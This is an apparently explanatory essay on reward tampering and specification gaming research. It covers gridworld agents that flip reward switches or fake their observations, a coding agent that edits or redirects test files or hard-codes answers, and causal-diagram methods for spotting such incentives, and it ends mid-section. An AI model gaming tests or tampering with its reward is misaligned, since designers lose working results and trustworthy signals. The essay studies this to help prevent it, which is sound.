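The optimal agent in these examples is a mathematical idealisation, but ordinary learning algorithms behave in the same way. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post about the paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a version in which the agent can push around words that state the reward rule, an idea borrowed from the puzzle game "Baba Is You". There are more rocks than diamonds, so the most rewarding strategy is to push the reward word and then collect rocks. A standard agent quickly discovered that tampering increased its reward. It collected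 more reward than an agent that the researchers had designed not to tamper, but did much worse at the task of collecting diamonds.

DeepMind's published code differs slightly from the example in the paper. It starts with the correct reward function and has no user tile, so the agent only has to step on the rock tile to make every object valuable. The code also keeps a hidden score, which always counts +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, regardless of how the switches are set. With all four objects in the goal area, the agent would receive a reward of 4 per step while the hidden score fell by 2.

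More recently, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used a variant in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. They trained their agents without the switch, then added it. The standard agent, which used a common algorithm that learns to predict the future reward of each action, then exploited the switch, and its true performance fell. The +10 reward makes the incentive to tamper much larger than in the original, so we can infer little from this result about how often agents would tamper for small gains. But it shows that an agent can take the tampering path by learning which actions are followed by reward, without any concept of a reward function.

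### Changing what the reward function sees

An agent can also leave the reward function exactly as it is and feed it false information. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. To model this, Everitt and colleagues use a partially observed Markov decision process, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has direct access to the state. Both receive an observation instead:

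Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

The new parameter Θᴼₜ describes how the observation depends on the features of the world that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The reward may then depend on the whole history of observations and actions, so the formula becomes Rₜ = R(O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ; Θₜ).

Some changes in the relationship between the world and the observation are harmless. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the relationship changes whenever the agent turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore give Θᴼ an intended range of variation and define input tampering as influencing Θᴼ so that it leaves this range. The range serves the same purpose as the intended-RF conditions in the other model, and the designers must specify both.

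The definition refers to task-relevant features, rather than the state of the world, because an agent can change how its camera relates to those features without changing how it relates to the full state. If the agent puts a picture of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still shows accurately what is in front of it, but its relationship to the diamonds has changed. Everitt and colleagues define this relationship, "somewhat loosely" by their own account, as the effect that intervening to change a task-relevant feature would have on the reward input a step later. If somebody took the diamond out of the goal area, a working camera would show an empty tile, but a camera with a picture taped to its lens would still show a diamond.

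The gridworld version works in much the same way. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and another adds a fake rock. Each fake stays in the same part of the view as the agent moves. Adding a fifth fake clears them all.

In the intended solution, the agent takes one step up, moves right and stops, which leaves the only diamond in the goal area. A standard reward maximiser visits the fake-diamond tile until its view is full of diamonds, then goes to look at the goal area. It gets reward for every goal tile in view, though it has not moved any diamonds into the goal area.

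The signalling path in this diagram is A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, and the honest path is A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂. Both go through the observation, so asking whether the agent affects the reward function's input doesn't distinguish them, since every agent that does its job affects that input. The paths differ one step earlier, in whether the agent changes the diamonds (S₂) or the camera (Θᴼ₂).

An agent has one natural reason not to tamper with its input: covering its own camera also blinds it, and it may need to see to earn later rewards. The path Oₜ → Aₜ → Rₜ₊₁ in the diagram shows this incentive to keep observations informative. The incentive is weak in the gridworld, where the agent needs little new information once it knows the way to the goal area. It disappears if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can then deceive the reward function and still see clearly. Designers who give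 the reward process a separate sensor, perhaps for reliability, may therefore strengthen the incentive for input tampering.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a case of this kind in their version of a game called Tomato Watering. The agent should water tomatoes that dry out at random, but stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The standard agent again got its reward from the illusion, and its true performance, which counts only tomatoes that are really watered, was poor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adopts the same distinction between the function and its input, and counts hiding an observation as input tampering, as well as falsifying a report.

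### Why keep the function and the input apart?

Earlier and alternative models allow corruption at only one point. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a principal looks at the state and emits a reward, as a chess judge might emit 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward passes through a "self-delusion function" before it reaches the agent. The function is part of the state, and the agent may be able to change it. If the agent alters its reward sensor to always report 1, it receives 1 whatever the judge emits.

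*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general version. Standard models assume secure feedback, meaning that the reward the agent observes always equals the true reward, so tampering cannot happen in them. *REALab* instead puts a corruption function between the feedback the designers provide and the feedback the agent receives. Its simulator stores a reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push like any other object. If the agent moves one block, the reward is wrong only until the simulator next writes one, but moving the other block shifts the reference point and corrupts every later reward too.

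A single corruption function can show that the agent received the wrong number, but not how this happened. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a personal assistant learns from its user's ratings, and the corruption depends on both the user's state of mind and biases in the information the user has. If the user is the reward function, Everitt and colleagues' models would separate these two causes. An assistant that makes its user easier to please by getting them hooked on games changes the reward function, while one that misleads the user about what it has done changes the input.

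Separating the reward function from the process that produces its input is useful because designers can examine them in different ways. Everitt and colleagues observe that a reward function takes a string of bits, so anyone with access to it can run it on as many strings as they like. The process that produces this input takes a state of the world, and nobody can set up arbitrary states of the world to see what a camera would show. A designer who suspects that an agent has altered a reward program can compare its outputs with those of a clean copy. This comparison would not reveal a picture taped to the camera, because the program still gives the right output for the image it receives.

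In the coding case, the reward has the form R(W; T), where the program W is the input and the test file T is the parameter. An agent that rewrites the test file so that any program passes tampers with the reward function, provided that the designers' conditions rule this out. An agent that makes the tests run on a stored reference solution instead of its own program tampers with the input, because the tests are intact but receive false information about the submission. An agent that hard-codes the answers only exploits the incompleteness of the tests. It tampers with neither the function nor the input, because unaltered tests run on the program it wrote.

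The word "wireheading" blurs this distinction. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it for manipulating how rewards are computed or observed, and describes it as "specific to tampering with the observation channel". When the term appears, it helps to check which variable the agent changed.

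### Limits of the two models

Everitt and colleagues state that reward function tampering cannot be determined in a standard Markov decision process. In the gridworld, the state can be defined to include the values of the two switches as well as the position of every object, so that S̄ₜ = (Sₜ, Θₜ). The new reward function R̄(S̄ₜ) = R(Sₜ; Θₜ) never changes. The agent has the same actions, rewards and optimal policy as before, but there is no longer a changeable reward function for it to tamper with. Stepping on a switch is now just a move towards a state that scores well, so the same behaviour would count as gaming, and the designers' mistake is having used a function that gives such states a high score.

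DeepMind's code is an ordinary Markov decision process of this kind, as is every environment in the collection, according to its documentation. It is a test of tampering because a comment at the top of the file explains that the two switches represent the agent's reward function. The label "tampering" therefore depends on an interpretation that the modeller adds to the probabilities, and no amount of data about the agent's behaviour could supply it.

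Input tampering does not have a sharp border with gaming either. The 2019 version of the paper treated the two as separate, but the revision describes input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming", in which the implemented reward function gives the wrong reward because its input is false. Other cases of gaming involve no false input, for instance when the function gives a high reward to states that the designers dislike. The gripper that hid the gap between itself and an object from a human evaluator is therefore an example of both input tampering and specification gaming, if the designers regard a blocked view as outside the intended range. DeepMind's collection likewise lists Tomato Watering under reward gaming, although the use of its bucket meets the definition of input tampering.

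Everitt and colleagues also make assumptions about the agent. They study online reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps learning while it acts, and they assume a single, fixed intended task. They do not model training and deployment as separate phases. In most of their diagrams, one graph describes both the world and the agent's beliefs about it, which assumes that the agent understands the general structure of its environment. They focus on incentives because, they argue, these indicate how agents will behave as they become more capable, but they accept that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance.

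The agent in these models pursues observed reward, so neither can represent the failure of the sphere-follower, whose implemented reward function and reward input were both correct.

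## Testing for an incentive to game or to tamper

Whether the coding agent gains by changing its test file depends on the functions relating the diagram's variables and on what else the agent could do. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues precisely define several kinds of incentive and give a rule for telling whether a diagram allows each one when the functions are unknown. A response incentive concerns what affects the agent's decision. Value of control concerns what the agent would like to affect, whether or not it can, while an instrumental control incentive also requires that it have the means.

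### What the agent responds to

With the background factors fixed, a policy produces some decision D. If we set a variable X to a value x and change nothing else, the same policy produces a decision D(x). The policy responds to X if D(x) differs from D for at least one value x and one setting of the background factors. X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the agent cannot choose a new policy in response to the intervention. Its existing policy may prescribe a different action for the new situation, however.

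To find possible response incentives in a diagram, the modeller first removes information the agent has no use for. In the essay's example, Mr Jones now sees a weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived before he decides about the sprinkler. He can water the lawn just as well if he ignores the newspaper, so the modeller can't infer anything about his incentives from that information link.

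The standard test for a useless link is d-separation. The modeller follows every route between the observation and any utility that the decision can affect, whichever way the arrows point. A route is closed if it passes through the decision or another observation, because the agent already knows those. But if two arrows on the route meet head to head at a variable, the route is closed there unless the agent knows that variable or something downstream of it. If every route is closed, the observation adds nothing and the modeller deletes its link. The route from the forecast back to the weather and on to the grass is open, so the forecast's link stays, but all the newspaper's routes are closed, so its link is deleted.

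The remaining diagram is the *minimal reduction*. X can have a response incentive only if a chain of arrows leads from X to the decision in this diagram. The weather meets this condition even though Mr Jones never observes it directly, because it affects the forecast he sees.

The rule can reveal incentives that designers did not expect. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, gender has no effect on grades, so its link to the prediction drops out. A student's school does affect their grades, and race affects which school they attend, so the predictor may have a response incentive on race even though it never observes race. The university could remove that incentive by withholding the school from the predictor.

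### What the agent would like to control

A variable X has positive *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves. Formally, let g be any new function for X that uses the same inputs as the old one, and let U(g) be the utility with g in place. X has positive value of control if max E[U(g)] is greater than max E[U], where the first maximum is over both policies and functions g, and the second is over policies alone. In a diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from X to a utility in the minimal reduction, which may pass through the agent's decision. Mr Jones would gain from a more accurate forecast because he acts on it, but would gain nothing from controlling when the newspaper comes.

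A variable can have value of control even if the agent can't influence it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once. The program can't make that happen, so the benefit doesn't explain any of its moves. The paper therefore defines a narrower incentive, which *Agent Incentives* calls the *instrumental control incentive*.

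The definition uses a nested counterfactual, which takes three steps to work out:

1. Find the value X would have taken if the agent had made some other decision d, with the same background factors. Call this value X(d).
2. Return to the decision the agent actually made, and set X to X(d).
3. Find the resulting utility, U(X(d)).

Suppose the agent has observed o. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in that situation if, under every optimal policy,

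E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Carey states the definition without specifying which d to use. The 2020 paper requires only that some alternative decision makes a difference, and the calculations below follow that reading.

For a content recommender, U(X(d)) could be the clicks that the posts the system actually showed would get from a user whose opinions had formed after seeing apolitical posts instead. Everitt and colleagues also picture this as an agent with two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. X has a control incentive if changing the first copy alone changes the utility. Statisticians call this change in utility a natural indirect effect.

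In the diagram, X must lie on a chain of arrows from the decision to a utility, or at the end of one. The modeller does not need the minimal reduction here, because information links lead into the decision, and a chain that starts at the only decision cannot return to it.

### What a diagram can and cannot settle

Everitt and colleagues proved that these graphical rules are sound and complete for diagrams with one decision. A rule is *sound* if any incentive it excludes is absent from every model with the same diagram. It is *complete* if it excludes every incentive that the diagram alone can rule out. For each incentive that a complete rule does not exclude, at least one choice of functions produces that incentive.

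The soundness proof for control incentives has two cases. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, a different decision leaves X unchanged. If no chain leads from X to the utility, resetting X leaves the utility unchanged. In both cases, U(X(d)) equals U.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues build a model for any diagram with a chain from the decision through X to a utility. The decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the chain copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The only optimal decision is 1. If X instead had the value it would take under decision 0, the utility would fall from 1 to 0.

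Response incentives need a more elaborate model because useful information can reach the agent indirectly. In Carey's proof, the agent must match a hidden sign, +1 or −1, which it can recover only by multiplying several observations. Setting X to 0 destroys one of those factors, and the expected utility drops from 1 to 0. This drop could not happen if the agent's decision had stayed the same, so the decision must depend on X.

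A model of this kind shows that at least one system with these arrows has the incentive. That system may have nothing else in common with the one the modeller cares about, so the diagram cannot prove that the modeller's system has the incentive.

### The coding agent's incentives

In the coding case, the permission is useful to the agent because the route from the permission through the test file to the reward is open. The minimal reduction is therefore the same as the full diagram. The diagram rules out a control incentive on the permission, because no arrow leads from the action to the permission, and on the designer's value, because no arrow leads from that value to the reward. It allows a response incentive on the permission and control incentives on the program and the test file, but only the functions can show whether these exist.

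The permission has a response incentive because, under the only optimal policy, the agent switches from editing to hard-coding if somebody makes a writable file read-only before the agent checks the permission. Designers who tested the agent only on tasks with read-only files would therefore never see it edit a file. Knowing the permission raises the agent's average reward to 0.85, from the 0.8 it could earn by always hard-coding.

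An agent that could set the permission would make every file writable and earn 0.9, so control of the permission is worth 0.05. Control of the test file's contents is also worth 0.05, and control of the program is worth 0.15. An agent that could always make the program correct would leave the tests alone and earn a reward of 1, because intact tests always pass a correct program. So the agent in this example cheats partly because it isn't good enough at programming.

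For the control incentives, we take the agent's best action and change one variable at a time to what it would have been if the agent had tried to solve the problem:

| Test file | Best action | Reward | Reward if only the test file changes | Reward if only the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable | edit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Read-only | hard-code | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the agent can write to the test file, it leaves a broken program and an altered test file. Restoring the original tests reduces the reward to 0, because a broken program never passes them. The test file therefore has a control incentive. Replacing only the program does not change the expected reward, because any program passes the altered tests with probability 0.9. The program therefore has no control incentive here, although the diagram allows one.

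When the file is read-only, the results reverse. No action can alter the tests, so there is no control incentive on them. Replacing the hard-coded program with the result of an honest attempt lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.6, so there is a control incentive on the program. Using the remaining action as the alternative does not change any of these results.

The incentive on the test file is absent because the permission blocks every edit, but the one on the program is absent only because the altered file happens to pass all programs equally often. If that file passed correct programs with probability 0.95 and others with probability 0.9, replacing the program would raise the reward from 0.9 to 0.93, and the program would have a control incentive. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. He suspects that an argument like the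 one for statistical dependence might work, since variables with an open route between them are dependent in almost all models.

### An incentive to leave something alone

The term "control incentive" is easy to misread because its definition requires the two expected utilities to differ without specifying which must be higher or what the agent does to the variable. If the agent becomes a better programmer, so that trying to solve the problem produces a correct program with probability 0.95, then solving is the best action whether or not the file is writable. The response incentive on the permission therefore disappears.

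The writable test file still has a control incentive. If the file were edited and the program stayed the same, the reward would fall from 0.95 to 0.9, so the agent gains by leaving the file alone. Carey describes a similar effect, in which penalising an agent for changing a variable gives it a control incentive to keep that variable near its baseline.

A control incentive on the reward process is therefore not enough to diagnose tampering. The modeller also has to check what the optimal action does to the variable and whether the designers' conditions allow that effect. Determining whether the agent altered the file in order to get reward requires a separate test of intention.

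### Why gaming is hard to see

Tampering is easy to locate in the coding diagram because it has its own path, from the action to the test file to the reward. Gaming shares a path with honest work, since an agent that hard-codes the answers and an agent that solves the problem both earn their reward along the path from action to program to reward. Both the weaker and the better programmer have a control incentive on the program, the weaker because hard-coding earns more reward than an honest attempt, and the better because a correct program earns more than the alternatives. The diagram is the same for both, though the designers get nothing from the weaker programmer and a working program 95% of the time from the better one.

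No improvement to the graphical rules could fix this, since they are already complete. The problem is that one node, the program, stands for both the thing the designers want and the thing that fools the tests. A more detailed diagram can separate them. The obvious choice is to replace the program with two variables, "correct" and "hard-coded", but these need definitions that do not logically exclude each other:

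- G: does the program work on inputs outside the test file?
- H: does it recognise the test inputs and return stored answers?

A program can have either property, both or neither. The action has arrows to G and H, and both have arrows to the reward, but only G has an arrow to the designer's value. If H is true, intact tests pass with probability 0.8 whatever the rest of the program does. If H is false, they pass only when G is true. An altered test file still passes any program with probability 0.9. For the agent's three actions, these functions give the same payoffs as before.

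Now take the original agent, which hard-codes the answers, and make the file read-only. If we set H to the value it would have after an honest attempt, the stored answers disappear and the reward falls from 0.8 to 0. If we do the same with G, the reward stays at 0.8, because the program still returns its stored answers to the tests. The control incentive is therefore on H alone. No arrow leads from H to the designer's value, so gaming now has the same structure as tampering, in which the agent also earns its reward through a variable that doesn't affect that value.

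The modeller had to know about hard-coding to draw this diagram. Another shortcut, such as a program that handles only short inputs because the tests contain no long ones, would need another variable. The pattern can also be harmless. If the tests run only when the program has the right filename, the agent has a control incentive on the filename, which the designers may not care about for its own sake. Paths that bypass the designer's value are places to look for a failure, but whether there is one depends on the functions relating the variables. These paths also do not distinguish gaming from tampering, because that depends on whether the modeller counts the variable as part of the reward process.

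The agent never has a control incentive on the designer's value, because that value cannot affect its reward. The designers lose their working program as a side effect. Carey defines an *impact incentive* for such effects. A variable has one if, for at least one setting of the background factors, every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. This is possible in any diagram where the decision affects both the variable and a utility. If the baseline is an agent that always tries to solve the problem, the designer's value has an impact incentive, because the baseline agent produces a correct program 60% of the time and the optimal agent never does.

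### How strong, and how certain?

To find how strong an incentive is, someone has to calculate or measure U(X(d)), which combines two courses of events that cannot both happen. In the coding case, the agent edits the test file, but the file is as it would have been if the agent had tried to solve the problem. Carey points out that experiments sometimes cannot measure such combinations, even in principle, without further assumptions. The test file is an easy case because designers can keep the submission, restore a clean copy of the tests and rerun them. It would be much harder to give a recommender's user the opinions they would have formed from posts they never saw.

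The graphical rules are most useful when people know which variables affect which but not by how much. Carey suggests that designers of AI systems are often in this position, because many of the arrows follow from their choice of objective and inputs. People who know less can't draw the diagram reliably, while those who know much more can calculate the safety properties directly, as in the coding case, where the diagram mainly helped to decide what to calculate. A fixed diagram may also be unsuitable if the causal structure changes with circumstances. For example, the coding diagram has an arrow from the action to the test file, but the action has no effect on the file if it is read-only. Carey mentions probability trees, which give each course of events its own branch, as an alternative for such cases.

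What a modeller draws as the agent can also change the result, as it did for the actor and critic. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that takes the action with the highest estimated reward. It may have a control incentive on the next state of the world if the modeller draws it as maximising reward, but not if they draw it as maximising the estimate.

Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of a control incentive means little in practice if one variable is a proxy for another, because an incentive to control the first may lead to the same behaviour as an incentive to control the second. Suppose the company also uses the test file to produce a public record of how reliable its software is. The agent has no control incentive on the record, because no arrow leads from the record to the agent's reward, but it would still corrupt the record every time it edited the tests.

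### Agents that make several decisions

The definitions so far cover one decision, but a coding agent takes many steps. Everitt, Fox and their co-authors describe two ways to extend the analysis. A modeller can treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then cannot say at which step an incentive arises. Or the modeller can analyse one decision at a time, keeping the agent's rules for the others fixed.

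With the second approach, the answer can depend on which rules the modeller fixes. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on 9, 9. If the agent enters 9 first, it has a control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the second digit no longer matters. Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive, according to whether it is present under all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, all policies, or at least one policy. In the lock example, the incentive on the second digit is present under all optimal policies but not under all policies.

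The coding case has the same structure if every file starts out read-only and the agent can unlock it before choosing its main action. Under every optimal policy, the agent unlocks the file and then edits it, for a reward of 0.9. If the file stayed locked, the reward would be at most 0.8, so the agent has a control incentive on the permission when it makes its first decision. If the agent's policy were always to solve the problem afterward, the permission would make no difference and this incentive would disappear. An observer could not tell from the unlocking step alone whether the agent was preparing to tamper.

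The single-decision rules can still rule out an incentive when there are several decisions. Carey shows that a modeller can turn all but one of the decisions into chance nodes and apply the ordinary rule to the one left. If the rule excludes an incentive there, all four versions of that incentive are absent. For value of information, the gain from observing a variable before deciding, researchers have found a complete rule for several decisions, provided that the agent never forgets anything it still needs. Carey leaves the problem open for agents that don't meet this condition.

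Holding the other decision rules fixed is harder to justify when several agents interact, because a change that helps one agent may lead the others to change their policies. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an adversary who becomes more cautious after learning that you have more information. The extra information can then leave you worse off, which cannot happen to an optimal agent acting alone against fixed rules.

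## Adding the training process to the diagram

An influence diagram describes a decision problem and leaves the modeller to solve it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that game theorists have traditionally treated their models the same way, keeping the procedure that produces the players' policies outside the model.

For a trained system, the coding diagram omits the training process. Training produced a policy from a reward function and an environment, and a different reward function would probably have produced a different policy. The diagram has a node for the agent's action but none for its policy, so a modeller can't draw an arrow from the reward function to the policy. The diagram also can't show that the policy will stay the same if the designers change the reward after training ends.

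### Mechanism nodes

A *mechanised causal graph* adds the missing nodes to an ordinary causal graph, whose variables are then called object-level variables. For each variable X, the modeller adds a mechanism node, written X̃, with an arrow into X. The value of X̃ is a function or table of probabilities that specifies how X depends on its direct causes. In the coding case, R̃ is the rule that turns a program and a test file into a reward. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, so Ã is the coding agent's policy.

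The modeller then draws arrows between the mechanisms. An arrow from R̃ to Ã means that changing how the reward works, with every other mechanism held fixed, would change the policy. In practice, according to Ward and colleagues, such an arrow belongs in the graph of a trained system if retraining under the changed mechanism would produce a different result.

Most mechanisms in nature don't respond to one another. Countries differ in altitude, for example, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere. Causal modellers often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way, and Dawid's 2002 diagrams had nodes for mechanisms but no arrows between them. The assumption fails for policies, because training or deliberation adapts them to their surroundings. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions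 had different effects.

Arrows between mechanisms can form a loop, unlike arrows between object-level variables. For example, if two competitors each respond to the other's policy, arrows run in both directions between their policies. Such a loop may have one solution, several or none. Hammond and colleagues therefore give each decision a *rationality relation*, which lists the decision rules an agent might adopt given the other mechanisms. The usual relation lists the rules that maximise expected utility, but a modeller can choose a looser one for an agent that settles for a good enough result.

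### Changes before and after the policy is fixed

*Agency from a Causal Perspective*, an essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, returns to Mr Jones and his sprinkler. If somebody replaces his lawn with grass that needs less water, and he knows about it, he may water less. Replacing the grass is an intervention on its mechanism, and an arrow leads from that mechanism to his watering policy. If somebody only changes the colour of the grass on one day, his policy stays the same, because no arrow leads from the grass itself to his policy.

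Hammond and colleagues call these *pre-policy* and *post-policy* interventions. The modeller calculates the effect of a pre-policy intervention by altering the model before solving for the policy, and the effect of a post-policy intervention by altering the model afterwards.

In the coding case, it matters a great deal whether a change comes before or after training. Suppose the designers reduce the probability that an altered test file passes a program from 0.9 to 0.1. If they do this before training, the agent learns to hard-code the answers whether or not the file is writable, and its average reward is 0.8. If they do it after training, the agent still edits every writable file, and its average reward falls to 0.45. Response incentives concern changes made after training, since they are defined by whether a fixed policy prescribes a different action in response to the change.

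When there are several agents, some may learn of a change in time to adapt while others do not. For example, designers might retrain a coding agent on new tests but leave the model that monitors it unchanged. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to these mixed cases. Earlier work had assumed that either every agent knew of a change or none did.

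### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse's decision D is whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse finds the cheese and 0 if it does not.

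A mouse that goes right can find the cheese in two ways. Either it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The total probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds in the remaining 30% of cases. Changing p or q can reverse the best choice:

| Probability of moving as intended (p) | Probability that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
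|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Here p is the value of X̃, the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the probability q is the value of Ũ, the mechanism that determines whether a given position yields cheese. A mouse that learns of a change in either one may switch direction, so both mechanisms have arrows to its decision rule D̃. The mouse could learn of the change through repeated trials, but if somebody moved the cheese in a single trial after the mouse had formed a habit, the mouse would still go right.

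These two arrows do not yet show what the mouse is after, since its policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese. *Terminal edges* make the distinction. An arrow from one mechanism W̃ to another, Ṽ, is terminal if it passes two tests:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when nothing downstream of W depends on W any more.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when nothing downstream of V depends on V any more.

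To apply these tests to the ice, suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, so the mouse has no reason to respond to a change in the ice. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position matters only as a means of getting cheese.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes both tests. U has no downstream variables to disconnect, so the policy still responds to where the cheese is. If the experimenter instead places the mouse in a random square regardless of its choice, the response disappears because the choice makes no difference. The arrow is therefore terminal, which means the decision rule responds to U for its own sake.

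### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that takes the results of interventions and returns a diagram with its nodes labelled:

1. Take each pair of variables, including mechanisms, and fix all the others. If changing one member of the pair changes the other, draw an arrow between them. Repeat this for every setting of the fixed variables.
2. Apply the two tests above to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the terminal ones.
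3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Everything else is a chance variable.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms, directly or through others.

In the mouse example, the procedure labels D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable. The modeller does not need to know beforehand which part of the system is the agent or what it wants.

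Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct diagram under five assumptions. In plain words, these are:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Chains of arrows from decisions to utilities connect everything belonging to one agent, and do not connect different agents.
2. Every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
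3. An agent breaks ties consistently, so it never changes its policy without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, and the agents can adapt to the change.

The authors regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. It fails when agents share a utility, as in assistance games, and when an agent's action has no effect on its own utility but its policy does. Suppose a firm's action affects only a rival's profits, and the rival's action affects the firm's profits. The firm's policy can still change how the rival behaves, but the procedure would wrongly label the firm's action and profits as chance variables.

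The second assumption is demanding for trained systems. Suppose every test file is read-only during training. A policy that hard-codes the answers for read-only files earns 0.8 whatever it would do with a writable file, because it never encounters one. Ordinary maximisation of expected reward does not determine what the policy would do with writable files, while Kenton and colleagues' assumption requires it to take the best action with those files too. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the proportion of writable files is relevant to the policy under ordinary maximisation, because it determines which situations affect expected reward, but it becomes irrelevant if the agent must act well in every situation.

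The first two steps would also take a lot of work on a large system, since they call for interventions on every variable. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' forum post, one of the authors said that the main value of the work is conceptual, because people can settle what a diagram means by referring to an experiment that somebody could run in principle. That seems right, and the method works best as a conceptual tool for a coding agent too. A modeller can ask what retraining would do without retraining the agent for every possible reward.

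### Where the mechanisms come from

The procedure assumes that the modeller has already separated mechanisms from object-level variables. A commenter under the forum post doubted that physical systems have such a division and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The author replied that repetition supplies a natural division. The reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it is an evolutionary adaptation.

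Kenton and colleagues show how the division arises with a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The modeller first draws the rounds separately, with the choice and payout in round 1 affecting the program's policy in round 2. Removing the first round's choice and payout then leaves a direct arrow from the payout mechanism to the later policy. Finally, the modeller merges the policies from different rounds into one node and the payout mechanisms into another. The diagram now shows a single decision, and the arrow from the payout mechanism to the policy summarises the learning.

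Ånestrand's master's thesis, *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024), sets out when this compression is legitimate. The policy must have converged, so that further learning would not change it. The variables it deals with must have a stable distribution, and the relationships between them must be the same at every step. Ånestrand acknowledges that complete convergence is a strong requirement, but expects the analysis to remain informative if the policy still changes slightly.

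The compressed model keeps every policy that training could settle on, and there may be several. It can also show that no agent emerged. If a learning rule produces the same policy in every environment, no arrow enters the policy's mechanism, so the policy has not adapted to anything.

### A recommender that predicts clicks

Mechanised graphs show where the earlier analysis of a recommender has a gap. This recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues considered this design safe because their diagram has no arrow from the user's later opinions to the predicted clicks, which rules out a control incentive on those opinions.

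However, if the company fitted its model to past users' clicks, Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graph has an arrow from the mechanism of later opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from the mechanism of predicted clicks to the recommender's policy.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a session starts with either a balanced post or an extreme one. Users who hold moderate opinions throughout click on 5 posts in a session, while those who become extreme click on 8. Starting with the extreme post costs one click, because moderate users skip it, but it makes some of them extreme:

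| Share of users the extreme post makes extreme | Predicted clicks, balanced post first | Predicted clicks, extreme post first | Recommender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 5.8 | extreme |
| 20% | 5 | 4.6 | balanced |

If people became harder to sway, the company's new data would change its prediction, and the retrained recommender would switch to the balanced post. Its policy therefore adapts to how people respond to influence. Kenton and colleagues take such adaptation as evidence that the system influences people in a goal-directed way, even though its reward never refers to their later opinions.

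The control incentive is still absent. If we reset the opinions of one user who has seen the extreme post to what they would have been after the balanced one, the predicted clicks remain 5.8, because the predictor uses only the original opinions and the post. The formal test covers one user with the predictor held fixed, but the designers also need to know what the predictor learned from all the earlier users.

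According to Kenton and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of predictor in mind, a fixed formula written without data on how posts change opinions. With that predictor, the arrow between the two mechanisms would disappear and the original conclusion would stand. The plain diagram is the same for both kinds of predictor, so a reader can't tell from it whether the design is safe.

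### An actor and a critic

The other correction concerns reinforcement learners that combine an actor with a critic. In Kenton and colleagues' one-step version, the critic produces Q, a list of the predicted reward for each action. The actor chooses an action A, which affects the state S and through it the reward R. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction equals the reward.

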